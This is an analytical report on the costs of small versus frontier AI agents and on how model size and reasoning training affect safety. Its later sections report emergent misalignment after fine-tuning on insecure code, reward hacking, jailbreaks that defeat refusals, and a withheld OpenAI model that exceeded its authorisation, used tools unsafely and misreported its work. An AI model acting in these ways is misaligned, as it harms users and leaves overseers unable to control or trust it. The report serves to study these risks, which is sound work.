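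He ran the agent under three budget settings and measured success on held-out tasks, which guards against instructions that fit only the cases he tuned them on. He counted the inference cost of the whole system, including calls to the larger model. In his main result, a cheaper system matched a frontier model's success rate at 7% of the inference cost, so its cost per success was also 7% of the frontier model's.

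Other work makes a gain from better instructions plausible. *Tau² Benchmark*, a report by the software company Quesma, describes an earlier experiment in which rewriting a customer-service policy as explicit steps and yes-or-no decisions raised GPT-5 mini's success by 22%. The number of tasks it failed in both attempts fell from six to three. A frontier model did the rewriting, which is a one-off cost, while the savings recur with every conversation.

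A cheap system could match a frontier model on a hard banking benchmark and still fail most customers, because the frontier model may fail most of them too. In one public benchmark, which *Learning on the Job* (2026) calls τ-Banking, an agent talks to a simulated customer, and a program checks whether the bank's records end up in the right state. Published frontier models succeed on about 25% of single attempts, and on about 40% when the prompt already contains the documents they need.

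Budgets also change the kind of system developers build. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building agents, sets spending limits for this reason. Its easy budget covers Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3 for every conversation, and its hard one pushes developers towards models like Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. According to the paper, a developer with no limit can get a good agent just by giving a frontier model the policy and tools. Under a tight limit, the developer has to trim the prompts and divide the work among models.

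Nambiar's costs exclude the time it takes to adapt the system. Suppose a frontier model costs $0.50 per conversation and the adapted system costs 7% of that, so each conversation saves $0.465. If an engineer spends four weeks on the adaptation at $3,000 a week, the bank needs about 26,000 conversations to recover the $12,000. A large bank might have that many in a day, but a small firm might never have enough.

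Four weeks is a realistic guess. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, in which 47% of respondents worked at companies that had replaced the model in a live application during the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. The survey covers every kind of replacement, including upgrades to more expensive models, but the work of re-testing and rewriting prompts is much the same.

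Nambiar's method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. Without it, a developer can't see which instructions need work. Unlike a benchmark, a bank's live conversations don't come with the right answers.

Companies have reported savings as large as Nambiar's or larger outside benchmarks:

- Banco Santander uses frontier models only to check whether an application meets its standards, then moves proven work to lighter models. According to Bloomberg's *How Soaring AI Bills Are Vexing Wall Street Executives*, this helped cut the cost of a loan approval from about €5 to €0.03.
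- The investment firm Bridgewater had its staff mark up documents to show which details matter to investors, and trained an open model on them with help from Thinking Machines. Evident's *Why cheap AI ain't cheap* reports that the model beat every frontier lab's at nearly one-fourteenth of the cost.
- Backbase (2026), which sells software to banks, trained a 12-billion-parameter model for $1,800 and puts its cost per query at 20 to 50 times below GPT-4.1's two to five cents.

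Each of these figures comes from a company with an interest in a good result, and GPT-4.1 was already an old model in 2026. Still, all three involve narrow work that an organisation repeats very often, which is where adapting a model pays for itself soonest. By Backbase's figures, the $1,800 would be recovered after 37,000 to 95,000 queries, excluding salaries. Evident warns that such savings are fragile, since smaller open models need tighter prompts and perform less well as users add more information.

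### Choosing a model for each step

A company can also use a router to try to get the large model's quality at close to the small model's price. But it is hard to know beforehand which requests the small model will get wrong. The models' own predictions are a poor guide, as Suvarna and colleagues found on command-line tasks.

A model's internal activity may indicate whether it will solve a problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activity before it began to answer. A router then used these estimates to choose among models of different cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the 93.3% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort for 37% less money. On MATH, an easier set of competition problems, it saved about 70%. Nearly every model could solve the grade-school problems, so the router simply chose a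 cheap 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for them.

These are single questions with short, separate answers, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which isn't available for closed models. Long agent jobs are harder to divide. One way is to have an expensive model make the plan and a cheap one carry it out. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, tested this for the company Workloft by replaying the logs of 20 real jobs that had cost $109 on Claude Opus 4.8. Their program handed a job to the cheap model only when the planning looked finished, and returned it to the expensive model after an error, a new file or a long stretch of reasoning.

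This saved 2.5% to 3.6%. Using the cheap model for the rest of the job would have saved 43% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 62% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but the jobs still needed planning after the handover. 38% of the steps after it looked hard, and all 20 jobs had a hard step well after it.

Alfred and Bob's result probably understates what routing can save. They judged difficulty by outward signs, such as a new file, which doesn't always require a better model. They never ran the cheap model on the steps it would have taken over, and it may have handled some of them easily. Their company would have had to risk failed jobs to find out, and it decided against handing those steps over.

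Customer-service results are another reason for caution about routing. In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, a vLLM router sent 36% of sessions to a cheap model, 44% to a mid-priced one and 20% to a strong one. It succeeded 73.0% of the time, whereas the mid-priced model alone succeeded 81.0% of the time. The router evidently sent the cheap model too many sessions that needed a better one. A router has to beat the simple baseline of using one adequate model for everything.

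### Nvidia's case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, makes the broadest argument for moving agents to small models. It says that most agents send every request to one large general model, although they mostly need it for simple tasks such as picking a tool, filling in its fields or summarising a result. The paper argues that small models can already do this work, are easier to adapt to it and cost much less. It also outlines how to convert an existing agent by recording its calls, grouping similar ones and training a small model for each group.

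The economic argument rests on the paper's estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents.

Together, the estimates imply a smaller saving than the first one suggests. If every call to the large model costs the same, moving 40% of them to a small model at a tenth of the price cuts the bill by 36%, and moving 70% at a thirtieth of the price cuts it by 68%. In both cases, the calls that stay with the large model make up nearly all of the remaining bill. An agent would cost a tenth as much only if small models took over almost all the calls.

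The factor of 10 to 30 roughly follows the ratio of the models' sizes, 10 to 25. Comparing sizes was a fair approximation for dense models, but many large models now use only a small part of their parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter, Inkling Small needs less than twice the arithmetic of a dense 7B model. It still needs far more memory, which matters most to people who want to run a model on their own machine. The calculation also assumes that both models generate about as many tokens and succeed about as often, and neither assumption is safe in agent work.

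A small model also needs enough users to keep its chip busy. The paper treats this as a serious objection, because a provider that serves a large model to thousands of customers at once may be able to match the price of a small model whose chip is half idle. It says the answer depends on the case, and the B300 measurements support this, since the same small model cost five times as much per token with one user as with sixteen.

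The share of replaceable calls is the weaker estimate, because the researchers based it on their own reading of what each agent does and did not replace the calls and measure the results. Workloft's logs roughly illustrate the risk. The potential saving there was 43% to 62%, which is within the range implied by Nvidia's figures, but only about 3% was available without giving the cheap model steps that looked hard.

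Nvidia has commercial interests on both sides of the argument. It sells machines for running models locally, such as the DGX Spark that Mane keeps on his desk, and publishes small models and tools for training them. It also earns enormous sums from data centres that run large models. Its later work fits better with using small models alongside large ones than with replacing the large ones. Nvidia's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that decides when to call larger models and other tools. Nvidia reports that the system beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on three benchmarks at lower cost, but part of its ability comes from the large models it calls.

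So far, OpenAI's customers have been moving the other way, toward its larger models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April 20 and November 22, 2026, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. The large models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold. OpenAI profits from this trend and wants to show it, and its data leave out routine work that companies have moved to open models. Still, the figures show that many businesses will pay for a stronger model when one becomes available.

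### Falling prices and rising bills

These comparisons go out of date quickly. According to Thoughtworks' *When the best model stops being the best*, the research group Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a new level of performance appears, at 66% per quarter, and slows to 32% per quarter two years later.

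Bills can still rise, because people don't keep buying the same level of performance for the same tasks. The consultancy Gartner expects the inference cost of an agent workflow to grow more than fivefold through 2028, because agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. If tokens became thirteen times cheaper but a company replaced a chatbot with an agent that used thirty times as many, its cost per task would still more than double. The agent may do work the chatbot couldn't, so the higher cost doesn't by itself mean worse value. Gartner's figure is a forecast, unlike Epoch's, which describes past changes.

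The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, it kept Sonnet 5's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but said that the new model cost up to 30% less per task.

Because prices are falling so quickly, a company that adapts a small model has limited time to recoup the cost. At Epoch's average rate of decline, a company that only switched to newer models would match Bridgewater's fourteenfold saving in about a year or slightly more. But switching also takes weeks of work, and Bridgewater could retrain a newer small model on the same marked-up documents, so its advantage may last longer. A firm with few queries to spread the cost over would probably do better to wait.

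## Safety behaviour of open reasoning models by size

Adapting a small model to narrow work can change how it handles harmful requests as well as its cost. Most open models come with some safety tuning, which trains them to refuse harmful requests, stay within their instructions and report honestly. Later training can weaken the effects of this tuning, even when the only aim is better reasoning. Published tests suggest that the smallest reasoning models are especially unsafe. Above a few billion parameters, training seems to affect safety more than size does.

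### Reasoning on and off in Qwen3

Alibaba's original Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason first, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the parameters. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with 1,128 harmful requests on subjects such as cyberattacks, privacy and crime, split evenly across three risk levels.

Reasoning made the answers riskier in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In mid-sized models, it made the answers less harmful and harder to act on, and the models refused more often. In the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, reasoning also made the answers riskier. The paper plots these comparisons but does not give the numerical values.

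It does give figures for the models in reasoning mode, on ten measures in two groups:

- Risk exposure is the average of four measures: how much of the reasoning is harmful, how many answers lack an explicit refusal, how harmful the answers are, and how practicable they are.
- Safety awareness is the average of six, including whether the model considers the user's intent before it turns to a safe alternative.

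With both groups on a scale of 0 to 100, the overall score is

overall safety = (100 − risk exposure + safety awareness) / 2

The table shows four of the ten measures and the overall score for each Qwen3 model.

| Qwen3 model | Considered intent | No explicit refusal | Harmfulness | Practicability | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.5 | 99.2 | 65.4 | 60.3 | 37.1 |
| 1.7B | 60.8 | 95.4 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 54.1 |
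| 4B | 85.5 | 54.0 | 11.0 | 26.7 | 64.6 |
| 8B | 90.3 | 70.2 | 10.2 | 20.9 | 66.6 |
| 14B | 91.3 | 59.5 | 5.8 | 24.6 | 71.0 |
| 30B (3B active) | 92.9 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 76.4 |
| 32B | 87.6 | 46.2 | 4.3 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| 235B (22B active) | 71.1 | 79.6 | 20.7 | 51.0 | 54.0 |

The 235B model has almost the same overall score as the 1.7B model. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable model treats a harmful request as if it had a legitimate purpose.

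Some of the measures are debatable. One of the awareness measures rewards longer and denser responses. Another rewards agreement between the reasoning and the answer, so a model can score well by reasoning harmfully and then answering harmfully. But scores on the four risk measures also get worse at 235B, so the reversal doesn't depend on the awareness scores. GPT-4o did much of the labelling, and its judgements agreed with those of 35 human annotators 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. A bigger limitation is that every request was harmful, so a model that refused everything, including harmless questions, would look very safe on the risk measures.

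Results from one family can't establish that large models in general become less safe when they reason. The reversal is based on the only Qwen3 model tested with more than 32 billion parameters, and something particular to that model's training could explain it. Its mixture-of-experts design is probably not the reason, because the 30B model has the same kind of design and got the best score of all 19 models tested.

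### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek's seven reasoning models have no such switch, but they cover a wider range of sizes. They are R1 and six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

The overall score was 33.8 for the 1.5B model and 38.5 for the 7B model. It barely changed from 14B to 70B, rising from 42.0 to 42.3. R1, at 671B, scored 51.4. The largest model was the safest here, the opposite of the Qwen3 result.

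R1's lead may come from its training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek followed R1's reasoning training with a second stage meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. The distilled models were trained only to imitate R1's outputs. R1's protection was still weak, however. The paper cites a test in which automatically generated prompts got past R1's refusals every time.

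Safety scores differed more between model families than between sizes. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 scored 69.8, DeepSeek's distilled model 42.1 and LG's EXAONE 39.5. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher than R1, which is almost 400 times its size. Qwen3-235B scored within three points of both R1 and Tencent's very large Hunyuan-T1, so its result is not unusual. The exceptions were the middle-sized Qwen3 models, which were much safer than anything else in the test. An explanation for the Qwen3 pattern may therefore need to start with how Alibaba trained those models, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

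### Three routes to a reasoning model

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked whether turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model preserves its earlier good behaviour. Their main set has 15 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Five are ordinary instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to follow requests. The other ten are reasoning models of similar sizes, which their developers made in one of three ways: fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning, or distillation from R1. (Distillation is itself fine-tuning on written reasoning, so those two routes differ mainly in their data.)

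The researchers tested six dimensions of what they call trustworthiness:

- safety, or refusing harmful requests
- toxicity, tested with 1,200 offensive openings that the model had to continue
- stereotyping, tested with about 3,460 statements that the model could agree or disagree with
- ethics, or judging whether someone's action was wrong
- privacy, or withholding personal details that appeared earlier in the conversation
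- robustness, tested with news questions, including some about events after the models' training

The table gives averages as percentages, except for toxicity, which is scored from 0 to 100. The "general jailbreak" prompt instructs the model to ignore its rules without naming a group to attack.

| Measure | Ordinary | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
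| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, instructed to avoid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyping, general jailbreak | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Short ethics questions, correct | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Short ethics questions, refused | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | – | 5.1 |
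| Questions about later events, refused | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

The reasoning models did worse on most, but not all, of these measures. The paper's summary chart shows all six dimensions getting worse because it uses models trained in different ways for different dimensions. For privacy, it uses the fine-tuned models, which leaked far more than the ordinary ones, while the distilled models leaked far less. It does use distilled models for refusing harmful requests, where the safety score fell from 80% to 20%.

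The averages also obscure the effect of size. In the ordinary 1.5B model, 16% of responses to neutral instructions contained stereotypes, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size and 43% for one trained with reinforcement learning. For the distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the figures were 2%, 1% and 0% respectively. The high averages for distillation and reinforcement learning therefore come almost entirely from very small models. Under the general jailbreak, the larger distilled models got worse by only one to four points, and some results improved under other conditions. Under a jailbreak aimed at a particular group, the distilled 8B Llama model produced stereotypes 22% of the time, compared with 79% for the ordinary one.

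Toxicity varied more with training data than with model size. Ordinary models scored from 8 to 33, distilled models from 16 to 23, and models fine-tuned on reasoning from 40 to 44. The distilled models averaged 20.3, almost the same as the 20.0 average for ordinary models of the same size and family. Distillation raised toxicity in the 1.5B Qwen and 8B Llama models and lowered it in the 7B and 14B Qwen models.

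The pairs are imperfectly matched, though, because DeepSeek made most of its distilled models from the raw pre-trained versions of Qwen and Llama, which never had the safety tuning of the ordinary models in the comparison. The reinforcement-learning results have a similar weakness. Kini and colleagues found nearly the same toxicity in a 1.5B model trained on mathematics and in another trained on code, and concluded that the reinforcement learning had caused it. But both models started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which already scored 23.3, compared with 23.6 and 23.9 after the reinforcement learning. The study is good evidence that small reasoning models often behave worse than the ordinary models a user could choose instead, but weaker evidence that reasoning training removed existing good behaviour.

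### Questions about events after training

The news questions test whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. Kini and colleagues used questions from August to December 2025, after every model in the study had finished training, so declining was usually the right response.

The ordinary models declined to answer about a quarter of these questions, the models trained with reinforcement learning a sixth, and the distilled models a twelfth. OpenAI's o3 similarly declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, o1. The ordinary models answered 5.2% of the questions correctly and about 70% incorrectly, while the reinforcement-learning models answered 3.8% correctly and about 80% incorrectly. These error rates are probably too high, because the marking required an exact match and would have counted a correct answer in different words as wrong.

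The models fine-tuned on reasoning declined 77% of the later questions and 74% of the questions about 2023, which fell within their training period. They answered almost none of the 2023 questions correctly. Their apparent improvement on the later questions came from declining most questions, largely regardless of whether they could know the answer.

Some of these refusals may have been failures to answer in the required form. On the short ethics questions, the 1.5B fine-tuned model was counted as refusing 100% of the time, but 0% with five worked examples in the prompt. A model that had learned to object to such questions would be unlikely to stop completely, so this one may have needed the examples to learn the form. The 7B and 14B versions refused slightly more often with examples, so this explanation doesn't cover them.

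### Why reasoning training weakens refusals

Training data for reasoning consists mainly of problems with complete solutions and contains few refusals. A model that imitates thousands of such examples learns to attempt whatever it is given, which can weaken safety even when the examples are harmless. Huang and colleagues compared an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with s1.1-32B, the same model after fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. It rose only to 29.5% for LIMO, which started from the same model but used different reasoning data, so the choice of data matters a good deal.

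Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because a verifier that rewards only correct answers never rewards a refusal. If training includes no harmful requests, nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse them. VibeThinker-3B's training stages, for example, reward correct answers, brevity and following instructions. Developers can add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but it usually applies to the average change. Kini and colleagues note that behaviour on rare or hostile prompts can still change a lot while that average stays small.

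Almost any later fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe, even without long reasoning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding that harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5% in dense models.

Kini and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure "drift", or how far training had moved each reasoning model's responses from those of the ordinary model. On neutral ethics questions, the drift of the 1.5B models was 19 after reinforcement learning, 27 after distillation and 410 after fine-tuning on reasoning. On the toxicity prompts, drift was 346, 357 and 474 respectively. The fine-tuned models also had by far the worst ethics results.

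Drift is hard to interpret because it adds up over every token of a response. An average difference of 0.1 per token gives a drift of 10 for a 100-token answer and 300 for a 3,000-token one. A model that reasons at length can therefore have high drift even if each step has changed only slightly. The researchers recognise this and treat drift as a warning sign rather than proof of a cause.

### The safety tax

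If reasoning training weakens refusals, a developer can try to restore them afterwards. Huang and colleagues tested this on s1.1-32B, LIMO and DeepSeek's 32B distilled model, fine-tuning each for five passes through 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal examples have a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request.

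The table shows the results for s1.1-32B in percentages. Reasoning accuracy is the average score on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500 (a set of competition mathematics problems).

| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8 | 56.3 |

The safety tax, meaning the reasoning accuracy lost through safety training, was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain lost about half as much accuracy as DirectRefusal for each point of harm removed, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as it had before reasoning training.

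Safety training also lowered the other two models' reasoning scores, but its effect on harmful answers varied. On DeepSeek's distilled model, DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% and lowered the GPQA score by 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score by only one point, but harmful answers fell only to 42.1%. On LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points, and harmful answers rose by one point.

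Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They trained only on safety examples, and five passes through examples that all contained the same short thought could easily teach a model to stop reasoning at length. Mixing in mathematics problems might have prevented some of the loss. All three models were the same size, so we can't tell from the results whether small models lose more, although small models would seem to have less spare capacity for learning both skills.

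Later work has looked for cheaper ways to restore refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several:

- using shorter reasoning in the safety examples
- writing examples that prompt the model to use safety knowledge it already has
- freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest

Safety training may also reduce a model's reasoning ability less when the examples resemble the model's own writing. Huang and colleagues suggested that this explains why SafeChain barely affected the GPQA score of DeepSeek's model, since another DeepSeek model generated the SafeChain reasoning.

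*SAVeR²* (2026) replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. It first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally applies several rewards that a program can check. It aims to keep reasoning accuracy at least as high as before. An earlier review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that the methods available at the time had reduced the loss of reasoning accuracy but had not eliminated it.

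### Reasoning over written rules

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series models, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and how to apply them through reasoning. Ordinary safety tuning gives the model examples of requests to refuse and leaves it to infer the rules.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, and writes out reasoning that applies the rules before it answers. A second model, also given the rules, scores the results, and the developer keeps the best ones. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model has to recall the rules from its parameters. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge with access to the rules rates as compliant.

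A model that can reason about why a request is forbidden should handle unfamiliar wording better and refuse fewer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. But it also needs to recall the rules and recognise when they apply, and very small models may struggle with both. In the Qwen3 family, the share of requests where the model considered the user's intent rose from about 41% at 0.6B to over 90% at 8B and 14B. Across all 19 models that Gao and colleagues tested, those that considered intent more often tended to give less harmful answers (a rank correlation of −0.95).

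On cybersecurity and privacy requests, models often recognised the user's intent but still gave some of the most practicable answers in the study, so a safety rule has to change the answer as well as appear in the reasoning.

OpenAI has also used deliberative alignment in smaller models, including o3-mini and the open gpt-oss-20b, but it is unclear whether the method protects them as well as it protects larger ones. In the OpenAI test where a user tried to extract a forbidden answer, o4-mini sometimes revealed it, while o1 never did. However, that test measured how well the models followed a system message, which is only part of what the method teaches, and the two models' training differed in other ways.

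The middle-sized Qwen3 models became safer when they reasoned, which suggests that a few billion parameters are enough for reasoning to help. The SafeChain results show that training on examples of reasoning about safety can reduce harm at 32 billion parameters, though much less than training on plain refusals did. This evidence is indirect, because neither study trained models to recall written rules. A direct test would be to train the same model family at several sizes, with and without the rules, and measure harmful answers and needless refusals.

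### Emergent misalignment and size

Narrow fine-tuning can affect far more than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave answers to unrelated questions about harming people and taking over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing like this. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

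Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. For an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described threatening and shooting the person.

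A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The researchers counted only the difference between the two copies' scores, since any fine-tuning can lower the score somewhat. They ran everything twice with different random seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Difference, first run | Difference, second run | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both runs |
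| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second run only |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second run only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second run only |
| Seven others | 4B–120B | – | – | Neither run |

The effect also appeared in GPT-4o. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the average difference. With medical data instead of code, the correlation was 0.90.

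This result is encouraging for small models, but the evidence is weak for the 200-billion-parameter threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein propose. Only three of the open models are that large, and two of them are versions of the same DeepSeek model. GPT-4o's size is undisclosed, so the researchers relied on an outside estimate of 200 billion. The two DeepSeek versions are the same size, but only the finished one became misaligned in both runs, so size can't be the whole explanation. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, even after the researchers controlled for size, and a finished model has more good behaviour to lose than a raw one.

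The kind of training data can also shift the threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on insecure code did not make Qwen3-32B misaligned, but training on medical data made about 42% of its answers misaligned. The 8B model reached at most 9% on the same kind of data. In another study they cite, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, larger models seemed less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant. Susceptibility probably rises with size over a wide range, with no firm lower limit.

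Misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore looked for the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment. On average, that checkpoint had learned 93% of the task, and in five of the seven affected runs it had learned at least 90%. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints they could not access, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

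Stopping early may hide some of the problem instead of preventing it. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained version. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at the same or lower training loss. The two results are compatible because stopping early leaves the loss slightly higher. The same study found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later get misaligned answers, so some of the unevenness seems to come from the original model.

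None of this suggests that ordinary reasoning training causes emergent misalignment, since mathematics problems with correct solutions are very different from insecure code. Reward hacking is a more realistic risk because small reasoning models rely heavily on automatic verifiers. Taylor and colleagues, whose work Schreiber and Goldstein discuss, found that training on reward hacking can produce broad misalignment, although the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Another study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite found that misalignment can spread through distillation, so a small model may also acquire it from its teacher. The way a small model learned to reason may therefore put it at more risk than its size alone would suggest.

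## GPT-6.1: the larger model withheld, the smaller released

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld the top model of a new generation because of its behaviour in alignment tests. A day later it released a cheaper model from the same generation. OpenAI compared the released model with an older flagship rather than the withheld model, and in its tests of earlier models the smaller ones didn't consistently do better, so the two decisions are weak evidence that small models are safer than large ones.

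OpenAI's GPT-6 models come in three tiers. Astra is the most capable and most expensive, Sol is in the middle and Luna is the cheapest. OpenAI has not published the size of any of them, including the two GPT-6.1 models, so "larger" and "smaller" here mean a higher or lower tier.

The model names can be confusing when comparing generations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists Sol as the flagship, with Terra and Luna below it. GPT-6 added Astra above Sol. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore means comparing two successive flagships, which tells us little about the effect of model size.

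### The cancellation and the release

OpenAI said on September 28 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name.

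The model had improved in one way, which was that it was less "lazy", or less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Jain spoke of a trade-off. One could arise because an agent that keeps going after a setback has more chances to work around a restriction.

Mint also describes an incident on September 20, when an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI said the agent was a different model, so the incident isn't evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. By November, ARC Prize was listing scores for a later model, GPT-6.2.

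GPT-6.1 Sol came out on September 29. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work. This Astra is the model released on September 3, not the one OpenAI had just withheld. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports some of OpenAI's results. Sol matched Astra on DeepSWE, a test of complex software engineering, at about a fifth of the cost. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, it came within 2.1 points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost. This second saving is larger than the difference in list prices, possibly because agents reread a lot of text and Sol's price for recently processed input is a tenth of Astra's. The saving was smaller on a set of scientific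 tasks, where Sol cost $5.47 per task and Astra $23.80. Sol's tokens on those tasks would have cost at least $27 per task at Astra's prices, so Sol did more processing than Astra.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports two of OpenAI's safety results:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
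| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

The last column in the article, labelled only "Astra", appears to describe GPT-6 Astra, because its 17.4% matches that model's score on the warnings test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The label is ambiguous because the article discusses the column alongside the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The larger model that OpenAI released was therefore safer on both tests than either version of Sol. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, we can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol behaves better than the withheld model.

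### Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and access

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. One rated Critical can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, while GPT-6 Sol and Luna are rated High. All three are rated High for biological and chemical risks, and none reaches High for AI self-improvement. The three GPT-5.6 tiers all had the same ratings, so the gap between the top model and the others is new.

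The table gives some of the scores behind these ratings, as percentages.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting recently disclosed flaws | 31.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Finding flaws in JavaScript engines | 85.4 | 66.3 | 34.2 |
| Breaking through sandbox defences | 45.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 41.4 | 44.4 | 34.9 |

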